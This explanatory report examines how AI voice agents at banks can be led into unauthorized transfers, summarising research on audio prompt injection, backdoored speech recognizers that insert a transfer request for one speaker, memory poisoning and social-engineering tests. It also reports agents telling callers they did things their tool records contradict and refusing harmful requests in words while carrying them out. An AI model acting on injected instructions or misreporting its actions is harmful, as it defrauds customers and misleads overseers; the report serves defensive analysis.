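The weakness is at least partly fixable. Thebaud and colleagues used the dedicated verifier from the table to turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the voice. They trained a single linear layer to convert that embedding into a form a language model could take as input, and trained a small set of weights added to the language model so that it would answer "Yes" or "No". With TinyLLaMA, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, the equal error rate fell to 1.03 percent on the extended list, 1.87 percent on the original and 2.20 percent on the hard one.

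That is much better than the untrained models, but the verifier alone made less than half as many errors on all three lists. The larger Ministral 3, given the same treatment, managed only 14.76 percent on the original list, and the researchers could not explain why. All the evidence about the voice came from the verifier, so a bank that only wanted a yes or no could read the verifier's score in ordinary code and skip the language model.

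A better reason to involve a language model is that it might explain its decision. *SpeakerLLM* (Nam, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also started from a frozen speaker verifier, but gave the language model more than the verifier's final summary. For each recording, the model receives 16 tokens from the overall embedding and 32 from the finer, moment-by-moment features that the embedding averages away, such as pitch. The system correctly identified whether two recordings had the same speaker in 96.1 percent of the original VoxCeleb1 trials. Three general audio models scored between 54.0 and 65.2 percent, where guessing would give about 50.

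A second version writes out its reasoning under three headings: recording conditions, how well the two speakers' profiles match, and the decision. It was right 97.1 percent of the time overall, but only 80.0 percent of the time when two different people had similar profiles (gender, age, region and so on). It judged one in five of those pairs to be the same person. The explanation was less reliable than the decision. Its summary of the profile evidence matched the reference label in 63.6 percent of trials, while always choosing the most common label would have matched in 52.9 percent. An auditor at the bank could read the agent's explanation for accepting a caller, but that explanation might be wrong.

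Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni to verify speakers without an outside verifier. They trained its audio encoder to distinguish 5,994 speakers, then trained the language model to compare pairs of recordings. The equal error rate fell from 32.03 to 4.37 percent on the original list and was 9.43 percent on the hard list. On CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech not used in training, the rate was 16.74 percent. When the model simply answered yes or no on that collection, it wrongly accepted about 65 percent of the pairs from different people as the same speaker.

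Asking the question in Chinese instead of English, about the same recordings, raised the share of strangers accepted from about 6 to 20 percent. The equal error rate barely moved, so the model was ranking the pairs about as well as before, but its dividing line between accepting and rejecting had shifted. A dedicated verifier has no prompt, so a bank that uses one doesn't have this problem.

### None of this tests a clone

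In the VoxCeleb1 trials, the wrong speaker is another celebrity who isn't trying to sound like anyone else, whereas the thief's synthetic voice is made to sound like the account holder. Neither the 1.03 percent nor SpeakerLLM's 96.1 percent therefore measures resistance to clones. There is some reason to expect clones to be a problem, because TinyLLaMA received only the verifier's embedding. If a clone's embedding were close enough to the customer's, TinyLLaMA would have no other information to tell them apart.

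In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) gave models an enrolled recording and a new one, and asked whether the new voice was the same person, a different person, or synthetic. Without training on this task, Qwen-Audio was right 27.71 percent of the time and SALMONN 43.75 percent, which the researchers describe as near chance. With training, both reached about 85 percent.

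When the researchers added a training objective for telling speakers apart, SALMONN's accuracy at that rose from 80.5 to 95.5 percent, but its accuracy at catching synthetic speech fell from 96.5 to 21.0 percent. Presumably a model that has learned to group recordings by voice will group a good imitation with the original. Adding a separate objective for synthetic speech and training on difficult pairs corrected this imbalance and brought overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The resulting model was more accurate than the conventional combinations of verifier and fake-speech detector that the researchers trained for comparison, but those combinations had lower equal error rates.

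Such training may not carry over to calls outside the laboratory. *ICLAD* (2026) reports no evidence that audio models can detect fake speech without adaptation, and attributes this largely to training data that is overwhelmingly real speech. It also reports that models adapted on scripted studio fakes fail to generalize to recordings from everyday settings.

### A second voice over the user's

An audio-native model takes in every sound that reaches the microphone, not only the user's voice. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plays a spoken instruction near the device while the real user is talking to it. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, can't control what the user says and doesn't need to time the sound perfectly. The instruction may be inaudible to people, audible but unintelligible, or plain speech that the user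 is likely to overlook, such as a sentence in a foreign language.

The researchers tested 11 agents against ten kinds of disguised commands. The average attack success rate ranged from 26.95 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.10 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Success varied even more by disguise, from an average of under 6 percent for whispered commands to over 81 percent for one of the inaudible kinds. These figures come from a sandbox, where another language model helped judge whether the agent had followed the attacker's instruction. They don't show that a bank's agent would have completed the transfer. The team also confirmed selected attacks on a commercial smartphone.

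Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, but it was not especially secure. With no attack, it carried out only 42 percent of users' instructions, against 93 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues call this a capability paradox, in which a model that is better at making out speech also makes out more of what the attacker says. Across all 11 agents, the correlation between carrying out ordinary instructions and following injected ones works out to about 0.8.

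That is a strong correlation for a small sample, but it doesn't isolate perception, because carrying out an instruction takes more than hearing it correctly. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a hopeful exception. It carried out 93.5 percent of ordinary instructions, but its attack success rate was 45.1 percent, slightly below average, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more susceptible to attack.

In many of these attacks, the injected voice sounded different from the user's or wasn't recognizable as a person's. An agent that checked each instruction against the user's voice would have had reason to refuse. The researchers built such a check outside the model, using software that separates overlapping sounds, compares the voices and blocks the input if a second voice is saying something meaningful. It cut the success rate of one inaudible attack from 70.55 to 2.32 percent, and that of another from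 81.55 to 33.95 percent.

It also raised false alarms on 35 percent of harmless requests when the background noise was an office meeting with several people talking at once. The researchers warn that it is less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well, because the voices then match.

Some assistants already filter out speech that isn't meant for them. Wang and colleagues, whose formula for authorization appeared earlier, point out that such a filter doesn't authenticate the speaker or establish that the request may trigger an action. A thief who calls a bank's voice agent would pass the filter, because the thief is speaking to the agent.

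### Instructions that nobody can hear

Suppose the real account holder plays the agent a voicemail from the landlord and asks it to note down the new rent. If someone has altered the recording, the agent may follow an instruction in it that the account holder can't hear. Even perfect recognition of the account holder's voice wouldn't prevent this.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied this threat. Their attacker can change audio that the user will pass to the assistant, such as a meeting recording or a song, but can neither see nor influence what the user asks. The attacker also needs access to the internals of the target model or a closely related one, which is hard to get for a closed system but easy when a company builds its product on a model whose weights are public.

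In tests on 13 models, the altered audio produced the intended misbehavior in 79 to 96 percent of trials on average, depending on the kind of misbehavior. The attacker had not seen the user requests in these trials in advance. The misbehavior included refusing to help, searching the web, downloading a file and emailing the user's calendar to a stranger.

Three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI were harder to attack. The researchers prepared the audio on public models and sent it to the commercial ones, which misused a tool in 58, 65 and 41 percent of trials. They had selected audio that already worked on the public model, so the rates for untested audio would be lower, but even 41 percent is enough for an attacker who can try again.

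Prompting the model to resist the attacks did little. Adding examples of such attacks to the prompt lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehavior. Asking the model to check its response against the user's request caught 28 percent of the attacks. One public model, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which happened to hold that attack's success rate down to 59 percent.

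### Having the voice, using it and enforcing a rule

A model can have information about who is speaking without using it, as Qwen2-Audio did when it answered "Yes" to every pair. It can also use the information but fail to enforce a rule that depends on it. Two recent benchmarks help separate these failures because the researchers also ran the tests with the speakers' identities written out.

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a voice assistant can use a speaker's voice to decide who may hear a secret. One speaker tells the assistant something and asks it to keep it between them. Later, either the same person or someone else asks about it, and the assistant should tell only the person who shared it. Three leading open models got this right about half the time in English, no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right 76 percent of the time.

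Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most informative case, scored 66 percent when working from the voices and 88 percent when given text with perfect speaker labels. The 22-point difference is roughly how much accuracy it lost by having to recognize speakers from their voices. With the text, it still got 12 percent of cases wrong, even though the labels showed who was asking. General confusion about the conversation is unlikely to explain these errors, since the model answered 97 percent of questions correctly when two people talked and nothing was secret.

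Training helped here too, raising the score of one open model, Kimi-Audio, from about 50 to 84 percent. The score dropped to 78 percent when the other person had a similar-sounding voice.

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the bank's problem by testing permission to act. It includes scenes in which one person asks the agent to do something that only another person may approve, and that other person may have agreed, refused or not yet decided. The best system, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting, handled 86.5 percent of the English scenes entirely correctly. Some of its failures may have been harmless, such as refusing a request that the right person had approved.

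When the researchers replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker, some open models improved greatly, which shows that their main trouble had been working out who said what. The two Gemini models gained at most 10 points and still failed 10 to 22 percent of the scenes about permissions and secrets. Knowing who had stayed silent did not stop open models from treating silence as consent. In scenes where the person in charge had expressed no view, they went ahead 29 percent of the time with audio and 33 percent with the labeled transcript.

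Lin and colleagues found a similar result with MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best open model in their test. After they separated overlapping speech into turns, telling the model who was speaking, to whom, and whose request it was raised its success rate by less than three percentage points, to about 30 percent. These spoken tasks involved several people with competing goals, so they are harder than a transfer, but the model clearly needed more than this information to complete them reliably.

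Even a good voice match shouldn't establish identity by itself. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) treats voiceprints as "observations of identity, rather than identities themselves", to be accumulated and revised during a conversation. Under this approach, the bank would store a degree of match and update it throughout the call instead of setting a flag once.

The bank would then need something more dependable than the language model to act on that record, because Baali and Raj's billing agent let impostors through even though its voice check was accurate.

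## How does one false input grow into a completed action?

Two kinds of mistake made in the first seconds of a call can reach the bank's payment service. One is a recognition error, which puts the wrong words in the transcript, as when a customer says "fourteen hundred" and the software writes "four thousand". The other is misplaced trust, in which the words are right but the system attributes them to the wrong person, as when the bank mistakes the thief for the account holder.

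Recognition errors often conflict with the bank's records. A misheard account number usually belongs to nobody, and a misspelled surname doesn't match the customer database. The caller may also notice the mistake when the agent reads the details back. If the agent mistakenly trusts a thief, these checks don't reveal the error, because the name, account and balance are all real and the thief has no reason to object.

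### The chance of getting through every stage

The thief gets the money only if the call makes it through every stage. Let *E*₁ be the event that it gets through the first stage, *E*₂ the second, and so on up to *E*ₙ. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{unauthorized transfer}) = P(E_1)\times P(E_2\mid E_1)\times\cdots\times P(E_n\mid E_1,\ldots,E_{n-1})$$

Each factor after the first is the chance of passing that stage among calls that have passed all the earlier ones. The formula is exact even if the stages aren't independent.

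Here is the running example with invented numbers. The second column of numbers is for a real customer making the same request from a noisy street.

| What has to go right | Thief on a clear line | Customer on a noisy street |
|---|---|---|
| The bank opens a session for the account | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The recognizer gets the request right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The language model picks a transfer and the right amount | 0.97 | 0.95 |
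| The agent records the landlord's name and account number correctly | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The policy permits the payment | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The payment service completes it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **All of these** | **0.63** | **0.43** |

The thief does slightly worse than the customer at the first stage, because the thief has to make the customer's number appear on the call. At every later stage, the thief does at least as well as the customer. About 37 percent of the thief's calls fail, compared with 57 percent of the customer's, so the thief's failure rate is not evidence that the system protects the customer.

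For security, the ratio between the columns matters more than either total. A stage that thieves and customers pass equally often, like the last two, doesn't change that ratio. Over the whole chain, thieves succeed about 1.5 times as often as customers. If one request in 10,000 came from a thief and every customer called from a street like this one, about 1.5 in 10,000 completed transfers would be fraudulent, a slightly higher share than among requests.

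Filling in such a table with success rates from separate tests of each component can give misleading results, because a call that is difficult at one stage is often difficult at the next. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), voice agents collected details such as names and phone numbers from simulated callers. When a call involved three details, the agents got each one right 75 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, the agents would have gotten all three right in 42 percent of those calls (0.75 cubed). They did so in 53 percent, so the errors seem to have clustered in the same calls, though this part of the study was exploratory.

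A thief can also call back after a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1, ten calls give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, unless the bank reacts to the failed calls.

### From an uncertain sentence to a definite command

The third row of the table hides a step in which doubt disappears. A conventional intent classifier has a fixed list of requests and computes a raw score *z* for each. A function called softmax usually turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

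$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose traffic drowns out half of a customer's sentence and the recognizer catches only "four thousand" and "landlord". The classifier gives raw scores of 2 to making a transfer, 1 to paying a bill and 0 to checking the balance. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the developer sets the threshold at 60 percent, the software goes ahead with a transfer, whereas at 70 percent it would ask the customer to repeat the sentence.

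The shares have to add up to 100 percent, so some request on the list always comes first, even if the caller wanted none of them. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 might mean that the sentence fits nothing on the list, but they produce the same 67, 24 and 9 percent. Developers can add a "none of these" option, but the classifier must then learn to recognize a wide range of irrelevant speech.

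Once the transfer passes the threshold, a 67 percent guess results in the same function call as a near certainty. The payment function has no field for confidence scores, even if the developer's code receives them, as it does from Amazon's Lex.

A score below the threshold doesn't necessarily stop the request either. The agent may ask, "Would you like to make a transfer?" Any "yes" that the microphone picks up will confirm the request, and "yes" is an easy word to recognize. If the doubtful sentence came from a television, the next word from the television might be accepted as the answer.

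A language model can ask an open question instead of choosing from a fixed list, but its function calls still have required fields, and it may fill one with something nobody said. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a call in which a customer explained two problems with an order. Before the customer had given any identifying details, Google's Gemini Live searched for the account of pat.doe@example.com, an address it had made up. The search found nobody, so it did no harm, but if the address had belonged to a real customer, the agent would have been looking at a stranger's account.

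### How ordinary mistakes spread

Most evidence about how errors accumulate comes from tests with no attacker. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) used software to play the caller in 213 scenarios about flights, IT support and services for healthcare staff. The software spoke with 12 voice agents, five times per scenario. A task counted as complete only if the database ended in exactly the expected state.

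For the seven agents that were cascaded systems, the researchers measured how often the recognizer correctly recognized key entities such as names, confirmation codes and employee numbers. This accuracy correlated with task completion at *r* = 0.93. On average, systems below 70 percent accuracy completed 37 percent of their tasks, and those above it completed 60 percent.

The likely mechanism is that one wrong character in a confirmation code stops the agent from finding the booking, but barely changes the share of words that are wrong, which is the usual measure of transcription quality. Seven systems is a small sample, though, and recognition alone can't explain how many tasks a system completes. Two of the systems used the same recognizer with different language models, and one completed 61 percent of tasks while the other completed 47 percent.

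Ray and colleagues tested audio-native models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85 percent. The voice agents completed between 31 and 51 percent with clean audio, and between 26 and 38 percent with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and found that authentication was the main bottleneck. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and they could not continue without the right account. In the chain-rule formula, this failure makes an early factor almost zero, which keeps the product almost zero whatever the later factors are.

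Bogavelli and colleagues found a similar weak point. The cascaded systems they tested authenticated callers in 60 to 89 percent of conversations, and the audio-native ones in 83 to 93 percent. Part of the difference came from agents that stopped responding. Agents that went silent when callers spelled something out mostly did so during authentication. One cascaded system's success rate rose from 65 to 86 percent when the researchers counted only conversations that finished properly.

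Asking the caller to check a detail often fails to correct an error. In Ray and Barres's test, the agents' first attempt at a detail was wrong between 42 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the model. When an agent went back to check a wrong detail, it ended up with the right one in only 24 to 37 percent of cases. The simulated callers spelled accurately and corrected every mistake they heard, but agents often kept their error or replaced it with a new one. A text version of the agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty came from the speech.

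Errors that get past authentication can be hard for the caller to notice. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls to an electricity company. Agents completed 56 percent of calls with two requests, 35 percent with three and 24 percent with four, although the longer calls also contained different tasks. When the simulated caller thought everything had gone well, it was wrong 54 percent of the time. The caller could hear "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether the agent had recorded the right amount or recorded a payment at all.

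In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier test with credit-card calls, 10 of 11 agents announced at least one action that their tool records contradicted. So a spoken confirmation is weak evidence of what the agent did, even for an attentive, honest customer.

Background speech causes a different problem, misplaced trust. With a television playing, the completion rate in Meyer and colleagues' test fell from 39 percent to 9 percent. The words were real, but some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it. The broadcast was technology news, so it mostly disrupted the calls, but the same confusion could have led an agent to act on a spoken command.

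### Honest callers are stopped more often than a clear clone

Some customers' accents make it harder for voice agents to complete their requests. When Ray and colleagues replaced the American voices in their retail tasks with a more varied set and changed nothing else, completion fell from 48 to 30 percent for xAI's model and from 71 to 60 percent for OpenAI's, but only from 45 to 44 percent for Google's. All the voices were synthetic, so the researchers treat these results as indicative.

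Bogavelli and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave their caller a French accent. The cascaded systems completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the worst-affected system completed 17 points fewer. None of the three audio-native models became significantly less accurate. The test used only one French-accented voice, so it can't separate the effect of the accent from that of the voice. Together, the two studies suggest that the drop in performance depends more on the particular system than on its architecture.

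Agents don't seem to compensate for this. In Ray and Barres's test, the gap between the voice an agent handled best and the one it handled worst was 15 to 28 points. The agents checked more carefully when a name or code was difficult or unfamiliar, but none did so for the voice it understood least.

A customer with an accent that the bank's agent handles badly may therefore fail at the first question. A synthetic voice doesn't put the thief at the same disadvantage, since the callers that agents authenticated in these tests were all software. The thief can also choose a quiet room and a clean line, rehearse the spelling of the landlord's name, and hang up and start again if something goes wrong. Retrying helps a lot because these systems are erratic and the thief needs only one success. One cascaded system in Bogavelli and colleagues' test met the accuracy standard at least once in five tries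 on 81 percent of scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row, as a customer would need it to, was 22 percent.

The asymmetry may disappear when the thief clones someone with a strong accent, because a good clone will have the accent too and the software may misrecognize it just as often. This matters only if the bank compares voices. If it relies on a phone number and personal details, the thief can use any voice the software recognizes well. The ratio favors the bank at stages such as a PIN check, where a thief who doesn't know the PIN will fail and the customer will succeed. None of these studies compared clones with the people they imitate, so the size of the thief's advantage is unknown.

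Better speech recognition would narrow the gap by helping honest callers, but it wouldn't stop the thief. When Ray and Barres had agents check each detail against the expected value and try again after an error, the share of calls with several details in which every detail was correct rose from 64 to 82 percent. That is a large gain for customers, but a bank that checks payee account numbers well would also be more likely to get the thief's payee right.

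### A chain with measured links

A tampered recognizer produces a false transcript of a genuine speaker. The false words don't clash with anything because an attacker has chosen them to suit the later stages. Krčo and colleagues tested recognizers designed to add a request for a 5,000-dollar transfer whenever one chosen person spoke. They measured how often the request appeared in the transcript and, when it did, how often an agent in a simulated bank made the transfer. Multiplying the two rates gives the rate at which both steps succeeded.

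| Tampered speech model | Request inserted | Agent | Transfer made, if inserted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% |
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% |
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% |
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | GPT-4o | 94.8% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | Claude Opus | 76.0% | 59% |
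| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | Claude Haiku | 48.9% | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives 96.9 percent for insertion and up to 87.5 percent for execution. The table omits both figures because neither matches the detailed results. Combining the best figure from each column would be a mistake, because the result, 88 percent, would pair Whisper's transcripts with an execution rate that GPT-4o reached only on Qwen's transcripts.

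GPT-4o's results show why the condition matters. It made the transfer in 95 percent of cases when the request came from Qwen and in 57 percent when it came from Whisper. Presumably the two speech models worded or placed the request differently, although the gap may partly be noise. GPT-4o's rate with Whisper had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across the three versions of Whisper that the researchers trained. Each figure in the table is an average over three versions, so the products are approximate.

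The attack would probably succeed less often against a real bank. All the recordings were of the actor Judi Dench. In a simpler version of the attack, where Whisper wrote a fixed phrase whenever the target spoke, the success rate was 90 percent for Dench but between 50 and 68 percent for four other actors. Limiting Dench's recordings to telephone frequencies cut her rate to 53 percent, again with very large differences between versions.

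The agents also worked from transcripts alone, so no customer was on the line to object if an agent read the transfer back. Even if a customer did object, a tampered recognizer could change "I didn't ask for a transfer" to "I did ask for a transfer" before it reached the agent. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add or remove a negation when the target spoke, and it did so correctly in 35 percent of suitable clips.

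The attacker doesn't need a high success rate, because one transfer is enough and the attack has another chance each time the customer speaks. Discovery is a bigger problem for the attacker. Whisper also inserted the request in 1.7 percent of clips from other speakers, although it inserted none in 500 clips from audiobooks. On a line that takes thousands of calls a day, that rate would put the same strange request into dozens of other customers' transcripts, and somebody would probably notice.

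### How one call weakens the checks on the next

A bank may refuse to send 4,000 dollars to a new payee until the caller reads out a code from a text message. The thief doesn't have the customer's phone, so the transfer fails. But suppose the thief had called a week earlier and asked for nothing except a change of phone number. Let *C* be the event that this first call succeeded. Then

$$P(\text{transfer}) = P(C)\,P(\text{transfer}\mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{not } C)$$

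Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the change succeeds 30 percent of the time, and that the thief gets past the code in 90 percent of attempts with the change and 1 percent without it. The thief's overall chance of getting past the code is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 28 percent, compared with 1 percent if the change were impossible. Almost all of that risk comes from the change, a request that involved no money and may have looked like routine administration.

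The bank in the running example would be even worse off, because it opens sessions by looking up the caller's number. After the change, the bank's records list the thief's number as the account holder's. Fraud analytics may flag the new number as suspicious for a while, but a patient thief can wait until the flag is lifted.

In the simulated shop in Ray and colleagues' test, the agent authenticates a caller once, by either email address or name and postal code. It may then change the delivery address on pending orders and the address in the customer's profile, if the caller confirms. In one task, a caller who has forgotten her email address gives her name and postal code and asks the agent to correct the address on two orders and her profile. A stranger could make the same call with only her name and postal code. If the shop checks postal codes against the profile, changing the address to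 one with a different postal code would also replace the code used for authentication. The customer might then fail the next check, while the stranger would pass it.

The electricity company described by Meyer and colleagues verifies callers more strictly. Account tools stay locked until the caller has given an account number, a full name and one further fact, and three failures block any further attempts. The tools then work only on the verified account, which prevents the model from accessing someone else's. However, a false verification covers everything else the caller asks for. The further fact can be a postal code or the amount of the last bill. Because the agent also explains bills, someone who gets in with the postal code can learn the bill amount. The amount is of little extra use at the same company, which would accept the postal code again, but another department or company may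 ask for it.

Later checks can also fail without a thief. When the agents in Ray and Barres's test chose how to check what they heard, they recorded a phone number correctly under all three sound conditions in 47 percent of tasks, and an email address in 8 percent. A bank that stores a wrong number after such a call will send its next security code to a stranger.

An agent's memory can carry a false input forward in the same way. Some assistants store facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the model's input in later ones. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack on text-based agents in which an attacker plants false records by talking to the agent, without direct access to its memory. These records later steer the agent's reasoning and actions. According to the survey, researchers have rarely tested such attacks on agents that take audio input, so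 there are no good figures for how often a planted memory would survive or be used.

Suppose the thief first calls to tell the agent, "My new landlord is called Harris, and this is the account number," without asking for a payment. The agent stores the details. Two weeks later, the real customer phones from home and says, "Send the rent to my new landlord." The agent fills in the payee from memory. The voice, the phone, the words and the wish to pay are all genuine, so a check on any of them would pass. If the bank later refunds the money but doesn't delete the stored entry, next month's rent will go to the same account.

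## What have tests of whole voice agents and real cases shown?

To learn whether falsified speech could lead a bank's voice agent to send money, researchers have to run the complete agent, with records to read and functions to call, and check the outcome, rather than test one component. Such tests are uncommon. A survey of audio agents by Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks cover acoustic robustness, privacy, memory or tool use separately, and that few follow a failure from one stage to the next.

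### Talking past the security questions

For *Aegis*, Li and colleagues built three mock businesses: a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatcher. Each had a database and a set of functions, so the bank's agent could check balances, send money, freeze accounts and request higher credit limits. They ran the agents on seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and the open models Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

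GPT-4o played the attacker, a caller with one of five goals and one of five personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a helpless elderly person, or someone claiming to work for the company. It made ten attempts with each combination, or 250 calls per model tested, and adapted to what the agent said. An attempt failed if the caller hadn't reached the goal within ten turns. A language model then read the transcript and judged whether the agent had complied.

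Li and colleagues tested models that could either read customer records themselves (direct access) or only send queries to software in front of the database and see the results (query-only access). The table gives the range of attack success rates across the seven models.

| Goal | What counted as success at the bank | Direct access | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | The agent gives out account information or acts on the account without a valid session | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
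| Privacy leakage | The agent reveals personal details, such as an address | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | The agent raises a limit or permission beyond policy | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | The agent accepts and records false information | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | The agent answers unrelated questions, such as math problems | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

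Li and colleagues also write that authentication attacks succeeded up to 20.8 percent of the time. That figure appears in a follow-up test in which xAI's Grok 4.1 played the attacker, not in the main results. The number of attempts is also unclear. Ten attempts with each of five personas make 50 per goal, so every rate should be a multiple of 2 percent, but GPT-4o's bypass rate was 10.4 percent.

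The zeros are probably due to ordinary code, rather than the model, checking the caller's identity. With direct access, the model can see the customer's security answer while it decides whether the caller has given the right one. A persuasive caller may get it to accept a nearly correct answer, give a hint or skip the question. With query-only access, the model passes the caller's phone number and answer to a function that compares them with the record. The model has no correct answer to leak, and persuading it doesn't produce the session token that the other functions require.

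This stops a caller who is guessing or bluffing, but not a thief who has bought the right answer. That thief would get a valid session, so the judge would classify the login as normal. For the other four goals, Li and colleagues gave the attacker a working phone number and security answer. If that attacker had sent 4,000 dollars to a new landlord, within the account's limits, the call would have met none of the five definitions of success.

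Privilege escalation still worked after the change because it starts after a successful login. The caller asks for something like a credit limit above what policy allows, and the outcome depends on the model's response. Two features of the mock bank may have made this easier than it would be elsewhere. Its credit-limit function could approve requests automatically in the test's attack mode, and its instructions barred the agent from refusing to help or sending customers to another channel, either of which a cautious clerk might do with a suspicious caller.

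Three people then tried the attacks against agents with direct access. They bypassed authentication in 13.6 to 22.0 percent of attempts, a rate 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the software attacker's on each of the seven models. Their results for the other goals were mixed. Three people is a very small group, and Li and colleagues report no human test of query-only agents, whose authentication the software attacker never bypassed.

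Switching between male and female voices changed the rates by at most two percentage points. Nothing in the test compared the caller's voice with an enrolled one. Callers logged in with a security answer and either a phone number, at the bank, or an email address, at the help desk. A perfect clone of the account holder's voice would therefore have done no better than any other clear voice. *Aegis* measures how often a caller can persuade an agent to break its rules, but it can't show how often a cloned voice leads to an unauthorized action. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

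### Rules that lapse when a caller insists

*VAmoS Bench*, from July 2026, tested 11 newer voice agents on handling lost and stolen cards for a fictional bank. Each agent went through 100 simulated customer calls three times, and about a third of the scenarios put the agent under hostile pressure. Grading covered the tool records as well as the conversation. The agents handled 63 percent of the 3,300 calls correctly, with individual scores between 43 and 71 percent.

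The agents were good at refusing direct attempts to get around verification. They refused in all 33 calls in which the caller used a branch manager as the pretext, and in 29 of the 33 in which the caller claimed to have been verified already.

The agents were much worse at withholding the reason verification had failed. Riley's instructions forbade giving out any account information until the caller's details matched. The agents passed only 13 of 33 calls in which callers tried to find out which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 in which callers tried to get a name or address.

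Such hints can greatly reduce the number of attempts a thief needs. Suppose the thief has five possible values for each of two details. If the agent says only that verification failed, the thief may need 25 attempts to try every combination. If the agent says which detail is wrong, the thief needs at most five, because each attempt tests one value for each detail and the thief can keep any value that is right.

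Riley's design resembles direct access in *Aegis*, since the model looked up the account and compared the answers itself. In the later test with an electricity company, Meyer and colleagues used a function for this that returns only whether the details match and how many attempts remain. Agents respected the restriction on account access in 99.0 percent of graded calls but made the required account changes in only 54.8 percent. The two tests differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The electricity company's callers weren't trying to break in, and a call in which the agent never verified anyone could still count as respecting the restriction.

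Riley also had to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before ordering a replacement, because whoever has the old card may otherwise be able to keep using it. The agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly when callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, and 13 of 33 when callers were merely impatient and tried to skip the offer. The rule was in the model's instructions, and the replacement function evidently ran without checking it.

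Agents also sometimes said one thing and did another. A review of the failed calls found at least 27 clear mismatches, 14 of them with no tool activity to support the agent's claim. One agent told a caller that it had canceled a pending replacement and ordered a new card, but the records showed only the order. In a test called GAP, described in Wang and colleagues' survey, agents refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out through a tool call. A judge who reads only the transcript, as in *Aegis*, could miss both kinds of mismatch.

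Checking only the final result can miss unauthorized tool calls made along the way. In the shared conversations that Lin and colleagues simulated, GPT-Realtime-2 reached the right outcome in 65.4 percent of sessions with tools, but that figure drops to 52.5 percent if sessions with an unauthorized tool call count as failures. For ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0, it drops from 50.0 to 26.0 percent.

*VAmoS Bench* used a single language model to grade the calls, with no human verdicts for comparison, and everyone who ran the study works for Veris AI, the company that operates the test platform. The callers were synthetic, as in *Aegis*, and Riley verified them by card digits, name, and address or phone number. Neither test included a voice check, so neither tested whether a cloned voice could defeat one.

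### Whom did the real frauds deceive?

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, to send 95 million euros abroad, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The fraud began with a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction.

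A caller then confirmed the request in the voice of a senior lawyer. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on *Corriere della Sera*, adds that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and recognized the voice, which was apparently cloned. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. The chairman told the finance director to make the transfers, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

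The cloned voice deceived a person, and neither account mentions a voice agent, but the request changed much as it would inside one. By the time it reached the finance director, it was a real order from the real chairman, for a sum that Il Post describes as normal for such a deal. The chairman's voice would have passed a check. The message, the call and the emails also seemed to confirm one another, though the fraudsters were behind all three.

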